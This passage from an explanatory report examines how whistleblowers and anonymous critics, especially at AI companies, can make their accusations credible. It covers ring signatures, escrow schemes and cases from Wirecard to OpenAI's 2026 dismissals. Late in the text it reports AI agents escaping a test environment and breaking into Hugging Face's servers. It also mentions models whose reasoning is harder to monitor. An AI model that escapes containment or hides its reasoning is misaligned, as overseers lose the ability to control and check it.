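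Each member needs a public key, which anyone can look up, and a matching secret key. Anyone can scramble a number with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can unscramble it. The tester's software would sign her message as follows.

1. It collects the public keys of all twelve testers, converts the message into an encryption key *k*, and picks a random starting number *v*.
2. For each of her eleven colleagues, it picks a random number *x* and scrambles it with that colleague's public key to get a number *y*.
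3. It calculates the only value of her own *y* that satisfies the equation below, in which *E* means encryption with *k* and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit.
4. It unscrambles her *y* with her secret key to get her own *x*.

*E*(*y*₁₂ ⊕ *E*(*y*₁₁ ⊕ … *E*(*y*₁ ⊕ *v*) …)) = *v*

The calculation starts from *v* and has to come back to it, which is why the group is called a ring. The signature consists of the twelve public keys, *v* and the twelve *x* values. To check it, a reader scrambles each *x* with the matching public key and sees whether the equation holds. A rival can't forge the signature, because step 4 requires one of the twelve secret keys. All the *x* values look equally random, so even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't tell from the signature which tester made it. A journalist could print the signature for readers to check without knowing the tester's name, so a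 court couldn't make the journalist reveal it.

From the proof alone, the manager has a one-in-twelve chance of guessing who sent the message. If the message repeats an excuse he gave at a meeting that only three of the testers attended, his chance rises to one in three. If the tester also objected at that meeting, and he thinks she is four times as likely to report him as either of the others, he will be 67 per cent sure that she did it. Signing as one of 3,000 employees instead of one of twelve testers wouldn't help, because he would still suspect the same three people.

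Rivest and colleagues designed ring signatures so that a signer can include other people without their knowledge. A whistleblower's colleagues may therefore come under suspicion for a message they have never seen.

With a basic ring signature, investigators also can't tell whether two messages came from two testers or from one who signed twice. They can with a variant called a linked ring signature, according to *Today's ring signatures and related tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They would need this variant to count a second message as corroboration.

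The main practical obstacle is that most employees have no public key that outsiders can connect to them. If only four of the testers had one, the signer could hide only among those four. The LessWrong post says the only real use of ring signatures is in Monero, a cryptocurrency. Its author has built a tool that uses the keys of Nostr, a social network with perhaps a few thousand users, but warns that the underlying software hasn't had a formal security audit. He doesn't expect many employees of Anthropic or OpenAI to join.

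An AI company could remove the obstacle by having every employee publish a key as a matter of routine. Employees would need to create the keys themselves, because a company that kept copies of the secret keys could forge a message, and readers could no longer be sure that a real employee had written it. Even with those copies, the company couldn't tell who had signed a message.

### Using accounts that employees already have

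Other methods rely on employees' existing work accounts. Some use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. StealthNote, a site for anonymous posts by employees, works for organisations whose accounts Google manages. When an employee signs in, Google issues a signed token that contains her email address. According to Aztec's *StealthNote*, she can prove that Google signed a token for an address at her company without showing the address. The site uses Aztec's programming language, so Aztec has an interest in promoting it.

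Company mail servers also sign outgoing messages to help recipients detect forgeries. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* describes working software that can check such a signature while keeping the rest of the email private.

The Applied Social Media Lab used the same email signatures in one of three prototypes that Trapp describes. The software generates a random grocery list, which the employee sends from her work address to her personal one. She then uploads the email, and a server checks the company's signature. The list has to be random and new, or an outsider could upload an email he had already received from the company. The employee presumably has to trust the server with her identity, because the email shows who sent it.

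Another prototype checks whether she is connecting from her company's network, while disguising which site she is visiting. This works only for organisations with well-known internet addresses, and a visitor using the office network might also pass the check. Trapp says Psst's fieldwork found little risk of outsiders posing as insiders, and expects lawyers or journalists to catch those who do. That may be too optimistic where the report concerns an AI company whose competitors would gain from a scandal. The third prototype proves that a site such as LinkedIn has verified her work email, and also works for former employees who verified their address before leaving.

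These methods show that someone works or worked for the company, but not what her job is. They hide the tester among thousands of colleagues, but readers can't tell whether she is a tester or a receptionist who has heard a rumour.

An official recipient may sometimes need to learn the reporter's name, which a ring signature is designed to prevent. *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for the European Union's whistleblower directive that admits only people entitled to report, lets them use pseudonyms, and can reveal their identities under controlled conditions. This could help the tester if she had to prove in court that she made the report. It could also expose her if the bodies that share control of the system colluded against her.

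### Waiting for a second reporter

The law professor Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed escrow for allegations in 2012. Callisto, the university system that keeps an accusation sealed until a second one matches it, applied the idea to sexual misconduct. Psst now applies it to technology companies.

The nonprofit Psst began accepting deposits of information from workers on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (2025). Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reported that August that Psst had five employees and a network of lawyers who work for free or for a share of any award. Workers answer some questions for the legal team and then deposit what they know in an encrypted "safe". Psst looks for other people at the same organisation with similar concerns.

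The depositor has to trust whoever holds her report not to read it early, leak it or lose it. The Applied Social Media Lab built a prototype that requires less trust. The depositor's computer encrypts the report so that only Psst can read it, then splits the result into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. Each report also carries proof of employment and a label, such as "Company Y, fraud". When enough reports have matching labels, the servers send their fragments to Psst, which reassembles and decrypts the reports.

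Suppose there are five servers and any three fragments are enough. One dishonest server can't release the report early or block the release by withholding its fragment. Three dishonest servers could put the fragments together, but they would still need Psst's secret key to read the report. Psst couldn't open the report early without the help of three servers.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as a match. If the label is as broad as "Company Y, safety", a colleague's complaint about fire exits might open the tester's report. If it is too narrow, two testers reporting the same cancelled test might choose different labels and never match.

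A strict rule can also leave a true report sealed for good. Suppose each of the tester's eleven colleagues has a 10 per cent chance of depositing a matching report within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one match is 69 per cent, but it falls to 19 per cent if only two of them know about the cancelled test. Even if all eleven know, the chance of a match in the first month is only about 9 per cent, assuming deposits are spread evenly over the year. If the company releases the model in a month, the warning will probably arrive too late.

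Psst partly avoids this problem because its lawyers can help before there is a match. AIWI's *Psst.org*, a page for potential whistleblowers, says Psst can fast-track urgent cases. A tester worried about an imminent release is therefore better off asking for advice straight away, even though this means trusting a lawyer as well as the software.

### Which of these systems people use

Freedom of the Press Foundation, which runs SecureDrop, and GlobaLeaks both publish figures on how many organisations have adopted their systems. There is much less evidence about the newer tools.

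| System | Stage | Evidence of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SecureDrop | In use | Over 60 news outlets |
| GlobaLeaks | In use | More than 30,000 organisations, by its own count |
| Psst's safe | In use since January 2025 | Press coverage of tech workers whom Psst has supported |
| StealthNote | Working website | Employees can post under their company's name |
| Ring signatures for whistleblowers | Unaudited tools | Demonstrations; real use is in cryptocurrency |
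| Applied Social Media Lab's proofs and matching | Prototypes | Public code and a demonstration of the email tool |
| End-to-end encryption for SecureDrop | Integration planned from 2026 | Security analysis and speed tests |
| Wechta and colleagues' system | Proposal | A published design |

The adoption figures don't show how many whistleblowers use these systems, or whether anyone identified them afterwards. An organisation might install GlobaLeaks to comply with the law and receive almost no reports. Kevin Poulsen, a journalist interviewed for the Tow Center's *Newsroom Practices*, said his personal SecureDrop got "plenty of use" but declined to give details. The Tow Center also notes that a source may never return after her first message, and a journalist can't tell whether she lost her codename, changed her mind or got caught.

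## Cases in which critics were called tools of a rival

The makers of reporting software rarely learn what happened to the people who used it. Beri and Baker instead studied whistleblowers themselves, using 30 cases from lists on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They considered only cases since 1970, and the ones they used run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Almost three-quarters come from the United States. They spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the wrongdoing and what happened next.

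| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| The first report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| The last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| The employer unjustly dismissed the whistleblower | 20–30% |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |
| The whistleblower seems to have had a grudge | At least 33% |

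The four people who sought anonymity (13 per cent) are Chelsea Manning, Reality Winner, Thomas Tamm and the source of the Panama Papers. Reporters at the *New York Times* knew who Tamm was, so his report was confidential rather than anonymous. Manning and Winner later lost their anonymity. Even if the sample were unbiased, four cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true share of about 5 to 30 per cent. Beri and Baker attribute the figure to the sample's bias towards famous cases and to stress, which may have affected people's decisions. They also point out that some whistleblowers have a good reason to go public, because everyone can then see if their employer punishes them.

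Beri and Baker's count of whistleblowers with grudges matters most when a company attacks its critic's motives. They found signs of a grudge in ten cases and no signs in eleven, and they couldn't tell in the other nine. All the reports in the sample succeeded, so at least ten people who seemed to have a grudge were still worth listening to, but the sample leaves out accusations that collapsed.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. It should pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, and penalties should exceed what a company gains by breaking the law. The law should ban retaliation, and officials should offer witness protection to people threatened with violence. The office should accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and protect names with good cybersecurity. It needs enough staff to process the tips. It should publicise itself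 through press releases and mandatory training, build trust by showing it is effective, and advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation.

At least 40 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's data doubted that anyone would act on their report, which is a good argument for hiring staff. Only four used a legal process that could have paid them, so the argument for rewards comes mostly from other research. Beri and Baker also think false tips do little harm to compliance as long as the office rarely acts on them. But in the Hamburg experiment, human prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports once whistleblowers had protection, so an office that receives many false tips may also neglect true ones.

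### Wirecard and the short sellers

Some organisations go beyond alleging a grudge and claim that the critic is working for somebody who will profit. Wirecard, a German payments company, said this about journalists at the *Financial Times*. In January 2019 the newspaper revealed that Wirecard was investigating a whistleblower's allegations in Singapore, according to The Irish Times. The newspaper's reports concerned allegedly forged and backdated contracts, according to PYMNTS, and Wirecard's share price plunged.

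Short sellers borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, so they profit when the price falls. Wirecard accused journalists at the Financial Times (FT) of colluding with short sellers. The German financial regulator, BaFin, banned short selling of Wirecard's shares for two months. In April 2019, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several short sellers and two FT journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma.

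The evidence for collusion was already weak. Almost two months before the complaint, surveillance staff at the Frankfurt stock exchange had reviewed more than half of the trading in Wirecard's shares and found no clear evidence of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg's *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021). BaFin had access to more trading data than the exchange, so it may have had other grounds, but Bloomberg couldn't establish why it went ahead with the complaint.

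The FT then hired a London law firm, RPC, to investigate its own reporters. Tobitt (2019), in *External review finds no evidence FT reporters colluded*, reports that the FT said the evidence did not support any claim of collusion. The newspaper had chosen and paid the firm, so readers who distrusted the FT had little reason to be convinced. Even an independent review of the reporters' phones and emails would not have shown whether the contracts were genuine.

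Wirecard's auditor settled the dispute over the company's accounts in June 2020, when it could not confirm that €1.9 billion in them existed. Wirecard admitted that the money was missing and declared insolvency. Ten weeks later, according to Talking Biz News, Munich prosecutors dropped their investigation of two journalists who had reported on the company. The Daily Herald reported that the prosecutors had found the reporting "fundamentally accurate" and had no evidence of concrete contacts with short sellers.

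Those are separate findings, and BaFin could have pursued them separately from the start. BaFin said it had also investigated Wirecard, but investors took its ban on short selling as a vote of confidence in the company. Mark Branson, who took over BaFin in 2021, has since admitted in an FT interview, reproduced on BaFin's website, that it "didn't meet all the expectations placed on a supervisor".

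BaFin also dealt with a critic who did have a financial interest. Fraser Perring had bet on a fall in Wirecard's shares when he co-wrote a critical report about the company in February 2016. Focus Malaysia's *Germany's long, lonely campaign* reports his account that he sent BaFin his findings that month and heard nothing until 2018, when he learned that he was under criminal investigation. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 2020. Perring's bet was a good reason to check his evidence before believing it, but checking it would have meant examining Wirecard, which a regulator can do whatever it thinks of the informant.

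### Peiter Zatko and Musk's lawsuit

In 2022, Peiter Zatko was suspected of helping Elon Musk, a suspicion that now also surfaces about critics in disputes between AI companies. Twitter was then suing Musk to make him complete his $44 billion purchase of the company. That August, news organisations published Zatko's allegations that Twitter's security was dangerously poor. He had already sent them to Congress and federal agencies. Whistleblower Aid, the non-profit representing him, named him as the source in the copy it addressed to the agencies.

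Twitter said it had fired Zatko for poor performance and that his "opportunistic timing" seemed designed to harm the company, according to Axios' *Twitter whistleblower complaint could help Elon Musk* (2022). Within days, Musk cited the allegations as a new reason to cancel his purchase of Twitter. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk cites whistleblower as new reason to exit Twitter deal* (2022) reports that Zatko's lawyers replied that he hadn't made his disclosures to benefit Musk and had started the process before anyone knew Musk was interested in Twitter. If so, Musk can't have been the original reason for the disclosures, although he could still have influenced what came later.

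Zatko's own finances don't settle his motive either. Time reported that he had received half his pay in Twitter shares, which lost about 9 per cent of their value when the news broke. If he had helped Musk get out of buying Twitter, any shares he still held would probably have lost more, because Musk had agreed to pay well above the market price. Wood's research suggests that people are more likely to believe someone who speaks against his own interest. But Zatko had also reported to the SEC, which can pay whistleblowers large rewards, so a reader who knew only about the shares would have missed a possible financial motive.

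Many people judged the accusation by Zatko's reputation. He had been famous among hackers for decades as Mudge, and Thalen's *Cybersecurity experts are standing up for the Twitter whistleblower* describes how the profession defended him. This was reasonable evidence that he understood security and had a reputation to lose, but weaker evidence about particular events inside Twitter, which his defenders had not seen. An anonymous report making the same claims would have had none of this support, and Twitter could have dismissed it much more easily as Musk's work.

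Zatko then testified to the Senate for nearly three hours. His account damaged Twitter's image but didn't give Musk the decisive evidence he needed, according to Fortune (2022). Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether he had personally heard Twitter mislead the Federal Trade Commission in calls or meetings. Carpenter (2022), in *Why Twitter executives shouldn't sweat a whistleblower's Senate testimony too much*, singles out the question as unusually pointed. It separates what a witness observed from what he concluded. An oath alone doesn't do this, because a security chief can sincerely swear that his company deceived a regulator when he only inferred it from documents or from colleagues.

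### An anonymous email and a sworn denial

The Delaware court had to consider whether Zatko had been in contact with Musk's side. Fortune (2022) reported that the judge, Kathaleen McCormick, had let Musk add Zatko's whistleblower allegations to his case but refused to delay the trial by four weeks. Twitter's lawyers then asked for any communications between Zatko and Musk's team.

On 6 May 2022, someone emailed Alex Spiro, one of Musk's lawyers, through an encrypted service. The anonymous writer claimed to be a former Twitter executive who had led teams involved in content moderation. The writer offered information about the company and suggested continuing through "alternate secure means". Twitter suspected that Zatko had sent the email. He had sworn in a deposition that he had not communicated with Musk or Musk's lawyers, and Musk's side had said the same in written answers.

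McCormick (2022), in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk, et al*, ruled that Zatko's sworn denial was "not dispositive", because nobody could yet assess his credibility, and that the email's timing and contents made it at least plausible that he had written it. She also noted that Musk's side had found only one copy of the sender's address in the law firm's files, but hadn't told the court whether anyone had replied or tried to identify the sender.

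Musk's lawyers had offered to search their emails for "Zatko", "Mudge" and his personal email address. McCormick pointed out that this would miss any early discussion of the email, because those discussing it wouldn't have known the sender's name. Twitter's list was too broad. One of its terms, which covered any word ending in "protect", produced more than 7,500 results in the law firm's files. McCormick allowed up to 15 terms, extended the search to text messages and paper files, and ordered Spiro to describe under oath what he had done about the email.

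Her order is a good model for testing an accusation of collusion. She asked for records that would look different if the two sides had been in contact, without dismissing the denial or treating the suspicion as proved.

The email also shows the danger of describing oneself to gain credibility. Its author cited a former job as proof of inside knowledge, and Twitter used that description to choose Zatko as a suspect, though he had signed his own accusations. The description either exposed him as the author or brought suspicion on him for a stranger's anonymous message.

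Musk agreed to complete the purchase just before the trial, so the court never ruled on Zatko's allegations or had to decide who wrote the email. In March 2026, a San Francisco jury found that Musk had misled Twitter's investors with two tweets, but did not find that he had schemed to defraud them (KIOS, *Jury finds Elon Musk misled investors during Twitter purchase*, 2026). A judge refused to set the verdict aside in July (Claims Journal, *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected*, 2026), although the court reduced it (Law360, *Musk Loses New Trial Bid In Twitter Investor Fraud Suit*). Musk has asked an appeals court to review the case.

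That verdict does not count against Zatko, because the jury was judging what Musk had told investors, mostly about fake accounts. Ned Segal, Twitter's former finance chief, testified that Musk had shown little interest in learning the true number of fake accounts (Gazetteer SF, *Former Twitter CFO takes the stand in Federal Court*, 2026). Segal had a personal stake, having sued Musk over unpaid salary and shares. But if he is right, Musk wanted reasons to back out of the purchase and would have welcomed any accusation against Twitter, whether true or false.

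### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had much better evidence than Zatko. She photographed thousands of pages of internal research and correspondence and gave them first to the *Wall Street Journal* and then to a group of other news organisations in the autumn of 2021. Time contrasted her with Zatko, who was largely asking the public to trust his account over Twitter's.

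She also had outside help from Whistleblower Aid, which represented her and later Zatko. Politico reported in October 2021 that Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay and a critic of large technology companies, was supporting her through his philanthropic organisations. That month Mark Zuckerberg told investors that there was a coordinated effort to use leaked documents selectively to give a false picture of the company.

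This was partly true, since Haugen's disclosures were coordinated. Several newsrooms worked from the same papers, and professionals helped her reach the public. But Omidyar's support mostly helps explain why so many people heard about the documents. A backer who pays for publicity can't change what Facebook's researchers had already written. He might influence which pages reporters look at first, which is a reason to ask for the rest.

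Facebook's main reply was that the documents were taken out of context. A company that says this has more or less conceded that the documents are genuine. The dispute is then about what they mean rather than whether to trust Haugen, which helps a whistleblower a great deal. People can still honestly disagree, because a genuine memo proves only what an employee wrote, not that the employee was right. Facebook could best have supported its claim by publishing the surrounding material, so that anyone could judge the selection without knowing who had paid for Haugen's press officer.

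*The Emerging Tech PR Template for Attacking Whistleblowers* (Weiss-Blatt, 2022) compares Facebook's response with Twitter's response to Zatko and finds the same five elements in both. Both companies complained of a false narrative, called the coverage a distraction from important work, discredited the former employee, told staff to expect more headlines and be proud, and promised to defend themselves. Weiss-Blatt compares only two companies, which she chose because they were alike, so the comparison doesn't show how common the pattern is.

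Haugen had thousands of pages of documents and Zatko relied much more on his word, yet their companies answered in nearly the same way. This suggests that readers can learn very little about whether a charge is true from a company calling its critic disgruntled, since the company might say so either way.

### When the hidden critic is trading

Suspicion of a hidden profit motive is sometimes correct. Investors often criticize listed companies online under pseudonyms, and readers can't tell whether the writer has bet on a fall in the share price. In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University, studied 1,720 of these attacks on medium-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices fell after the attacks and then sharply recovered. Mitts thinks the writers probably caused this by trading options, contracts that can multiply the profit from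 a short-lived fall. He estimates that the attacks mispriced shares by more than $20.1 billion in total, or about $12 million per attack.

It is suspicious when the share price recovers soon after an attack. Suppose an author bets against a share at $100, publishes an attack and buys the share back at $92, making $8. If the price returns to $99 within the week, an investor who believed the attack and kept the same bet open makes only $1. An author who expects his accusation to hold up has less reason to close his bet so quickly.

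Mitts also compared writing styles and concluded that authors exploited readers' trust, then switched to a new name once they had lost it. Such an author, like a rival AI company that posts unsigned, can make a false charge without lasting damage to their reputation, but in this case Mitts had trading data to support the suspicion.

His findings have other possible explanations. Investors may overreact to honest bad news and calm down a few days later. The people trading options may include readers who noticed the article early, or investors acting on the same public information as its author. Matching writing styles is also unreliable for short texts, and an average over 1,720 attacks doesn't show which of them were false.

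The 2016 report on Wirecard that Perring co-wrote appeared under the name Zatarra Research, without its authors' names, and its authors stood to profit. Wirecard's shares fell sharply, then recovered and eventually rose far above their earlier price, which seemed to show that the critics had been wrong. The company collapsed four years after the report. The collapse doesn't vindicate every claim in the report, but it shows that a recovery in the share price doesn't prove an accusation false, because investors can be wrong to dismiss it.

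A regulator can investigate this suspicion better than readers can, because it can find out who traded before publication and how soon they closed their positions. If it finds such trades, it should investigate the author for manipulation and still check the accusation. If an author has used the same pseudonym for years, readers could learn something by looking up earlier claims made under it, but that record would also help an employer identify an insider.

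A tester at a listed AI company can take the simpler precaution of keeping her shares when she posts anonymously about the skipped test. She can later show an investigator that she stood to lose money when the price fell. If she sells before posting, her trades will look like a manipulator's, and she may be breaking insider trading law.

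## Cases at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Elon Musk used Zatko's accusations as a buyer trying to get out of a purchase, but in the disputes over OpenAI he is a competitor. He helped found the company, left it, launched the rival developer xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* mentions that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit partly by pointing out that Musk competes with it. Some of OpenAI's other critics have since had to deny working for him.

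| Case | Who knew the critics' names | What both sides or outsiders confirm | What rests on one side's word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter that Musk circulated, November 2023 | Possibly only the writers | Very little | That former employees wrote it |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | Everyone, for those who spoke openly | What the agreements contained | What Altman knew about them |
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | Everyone, for seven of the thirteen | The seven named signers' jobs | The other six signers' jobs |
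| Subpoenas to non-profits, 2025 | Everyone | That OpenAI sent them | That the recipients had no ties to Musk |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Everyone | His job, and that other researchers share his fears | His reasons for leaving |
| Three dismissals, October 2026 | Everyone | The dismissals and the use of Signal | Why OpenAI dismissed them |
| Axios report, November 2026 | Presumably the reporter | That unreleased models are more capable and harder to monitor | How badly the models behaved in internal tests |

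### An unsigned letter from a competitor's account

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, while Altman was negotiating his return, Elon Musk posted a link to a letter to the board from people who called themselves concerned former employees. They accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of deceit and manipulation, and asked the board to widen its investigation. Musk commented that the concerns seemed worth investigating.

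Readers had no way to check that the letter's writers had ever worked at OpenAI. Musk's post didn't show that the letter was genuine, because he had a reason to share it either way. The board's own announcement had made the main charge public four days earlier, so an outsider could have repeated it.

Later reports made the charge more plausible. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes claims that board members suspected Altman of "a pattern of manipulative behaviour", and that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had listed 20 occasions when he believed Altman had misled executives. These people had worked closely with Altman, so their suspicions deserve more weight than an unsigned letter, though they don't show who wrote it.

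In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites, employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially. Anyone too frightened to sign the letter would therefore have had to give evidence without confidentiality or not at all. The investigation's conclusion may be right, but it is weak evidence about what frightened employees knew.

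### Paying to keep the right to criticise

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. OpenAI soon told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise.

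The documents and the company's apology establish what the agreements contained. The only evidence for Altman's claim that he didn't know is his word, but his signature on the papers doesn't prove that he read them. OpenAI never took back any equity, but that matters little because a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 and said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. He had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI, an AI system about as capable as people at most work. Giving up equity suggests that he meant this, but nobody could check a prediction about how the company would behave.

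Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, said his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it 20 per cent of the company's total. This charge would be easier to check, but only OpenAI has the records of how much the team received.

Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI, and only some had explained why. The exit agreements make it hard to learn anything from the others' silence. In the earlier example, a reader was 20 per cent confident that a company had skipped a test, and this fell to 15 per cent if no insider reported it. If an agreement silences nine in ten of the insiders who would have spoken, the reader's confidence should fall only to 19.6 per cent.

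### Seven names and six blanks

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked companies to drop agreements that ban criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert body.

Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. The other two signers, from Google DeepMind, also gave theirs. If the five named OpenAI signers had been chosen at random from the eleven, all five would have been former employees only about 5 per cent of the time. So the pattern probably isn't due to chance, and the obvious explanation is that current employees had a job to lose.

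The named signers also made the anonymous ones more credible, because they were putting their own reputations behind the letter and readers could reasonably assume that they knew who the other six were. This form of authentication needs no software, but readers have to trust the named signers.

The letter mostly proposed rules, and readers can judge whether a rule is sensible without knowing who suggested it. If the signers had instead accused OpenAI of skipping a particular test, the accusation's credibility would have depended much more on the four anonymous people who still worked there.

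### Subpoenas to the critics

In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profits, many of which had criticised its plan to restructure. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that several groups had come out against the plan after Musk sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with them. One recipient, the AI policy group Encode, had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring.

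Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, denied that Musk had anything to do with the group. He said a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home, and that it demanded his private messages about California's SB 53, including any with former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a small watchdog, also denied having Musk's support and said the dispute had made it hard for his group to get insurance. Kwon defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation.

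Encode's brief gave OpenAI a reason to ask questions, but showed only that Encode and Musk wanted the same ruling. To find out whether they were working together, OpenAI could have asked Encode for records of payments from Musk or his companies and for its messages with his lawyers. Messages between Encode and former OpenAI employees would reveal little about Musk unless they mentioned him, but they could expose people who had spoken to Encode in confidence. A tester who wants to confide in a small non-profit should therefore ask what it would do if her employer demanded its messages, and whether it could afford to fight the demand.

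According to Calvin, Encode replied that it would hand over nothing because Musk wasn't involved, and OpenAI never answered. If so, the subpoena neither produced evidence of coordination nor let anyone verify Encode's denial. The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit was unlikely to settle the matter, because his claims concerned OpenAI's promises and restructuring, not who paid its other critics.

Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Speaking against his own interest makes him more believable, but he was giving an opinion about something already public. A colleague revealing a secret would have taken a much greater risk.

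### A resignation that executives agreed with

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the attack. Their report came out in late August, and days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article, he warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity.

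Public statements confirm that some researchers think this. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post by Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, who put the chance that AI will kill all humans at more than 10 per cent. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that in July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a call to slow down AI development. But these people read one another's arguments and work on similar systems, so their opinions aren't independent.

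Coxon's warning drew support instead of the usual denials. After he resigned, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed "pacing" the most advanced AI research. Mills reports that Anthropic's alignment lead, who oversees research on making models do what people intend, wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

The common suspicion that such warnings are marketing is more reasonable for the executives than for Coxon. A company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful, and Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. Coxon, however, had left before his equity vested, NDTV reported in September 2026. He may still have gained attention or a better job, but losing the equity would have been an expensive way to get either.

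The executives' actions are a better test of their sincerity than their warnings, because holding back a model is much harder for a company than calling one dangerous. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. This would be a real sacrifice, but outsiders can't tell how long the delay was or whether the company would have needed it anyway.

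### Three dismissals and a search for a leak

Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Balesni and Korbak both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". All three wanted companies to preserve the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. People can read it to check whether the model is planning something it shouldn't.

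On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for whoever had leaked this. According to Hindustan Times, security staff questioned several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. About a week later OpenAI called the three employees to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

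| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety groups | He had permission, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked |

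Wang says she opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves open whether the company objected to how she used the access.

OpenAI's public explanation is much vaguer. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. It also said it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish an employee's misconduct, but it doesn't explain why the researchers,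 by their account, never received the reasons in writing.

Both sides agree that Signal was involved. Korbak says he used it to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI says it hadn't approved the app but denies that this was the only reason for the dismissals. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence that someone leaked. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Suppose 80 per cent of leakers use them, and so do 60 per cent of safety researchers who have leaked nothing. An investigator who was 20 per cent confident that a researcher was the leaker should become only 25 per cent confident after learning that the researcher uses them. But deleted messages can't clear anyone either. If Korbak's messages were harmless, keeping them might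 have helped him prove it.

OpenAI also had a legitimate secret to protect. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, it told its employees not to share model architectures (internal designs) with them because the risk of a leak was too high. So a company can want outside scrutiny and still object to discussions about architecture through an unapproved app. Anthropic's rule doesn't show that any such discussion took place.

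### What the researchers wanted, and what they could know

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the company was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. OpenAI says the policies are clear. It could settle part of this disagreement by publishing each dated version of its rules on outside contact, which would not require disclosing anything personal about the researchers.

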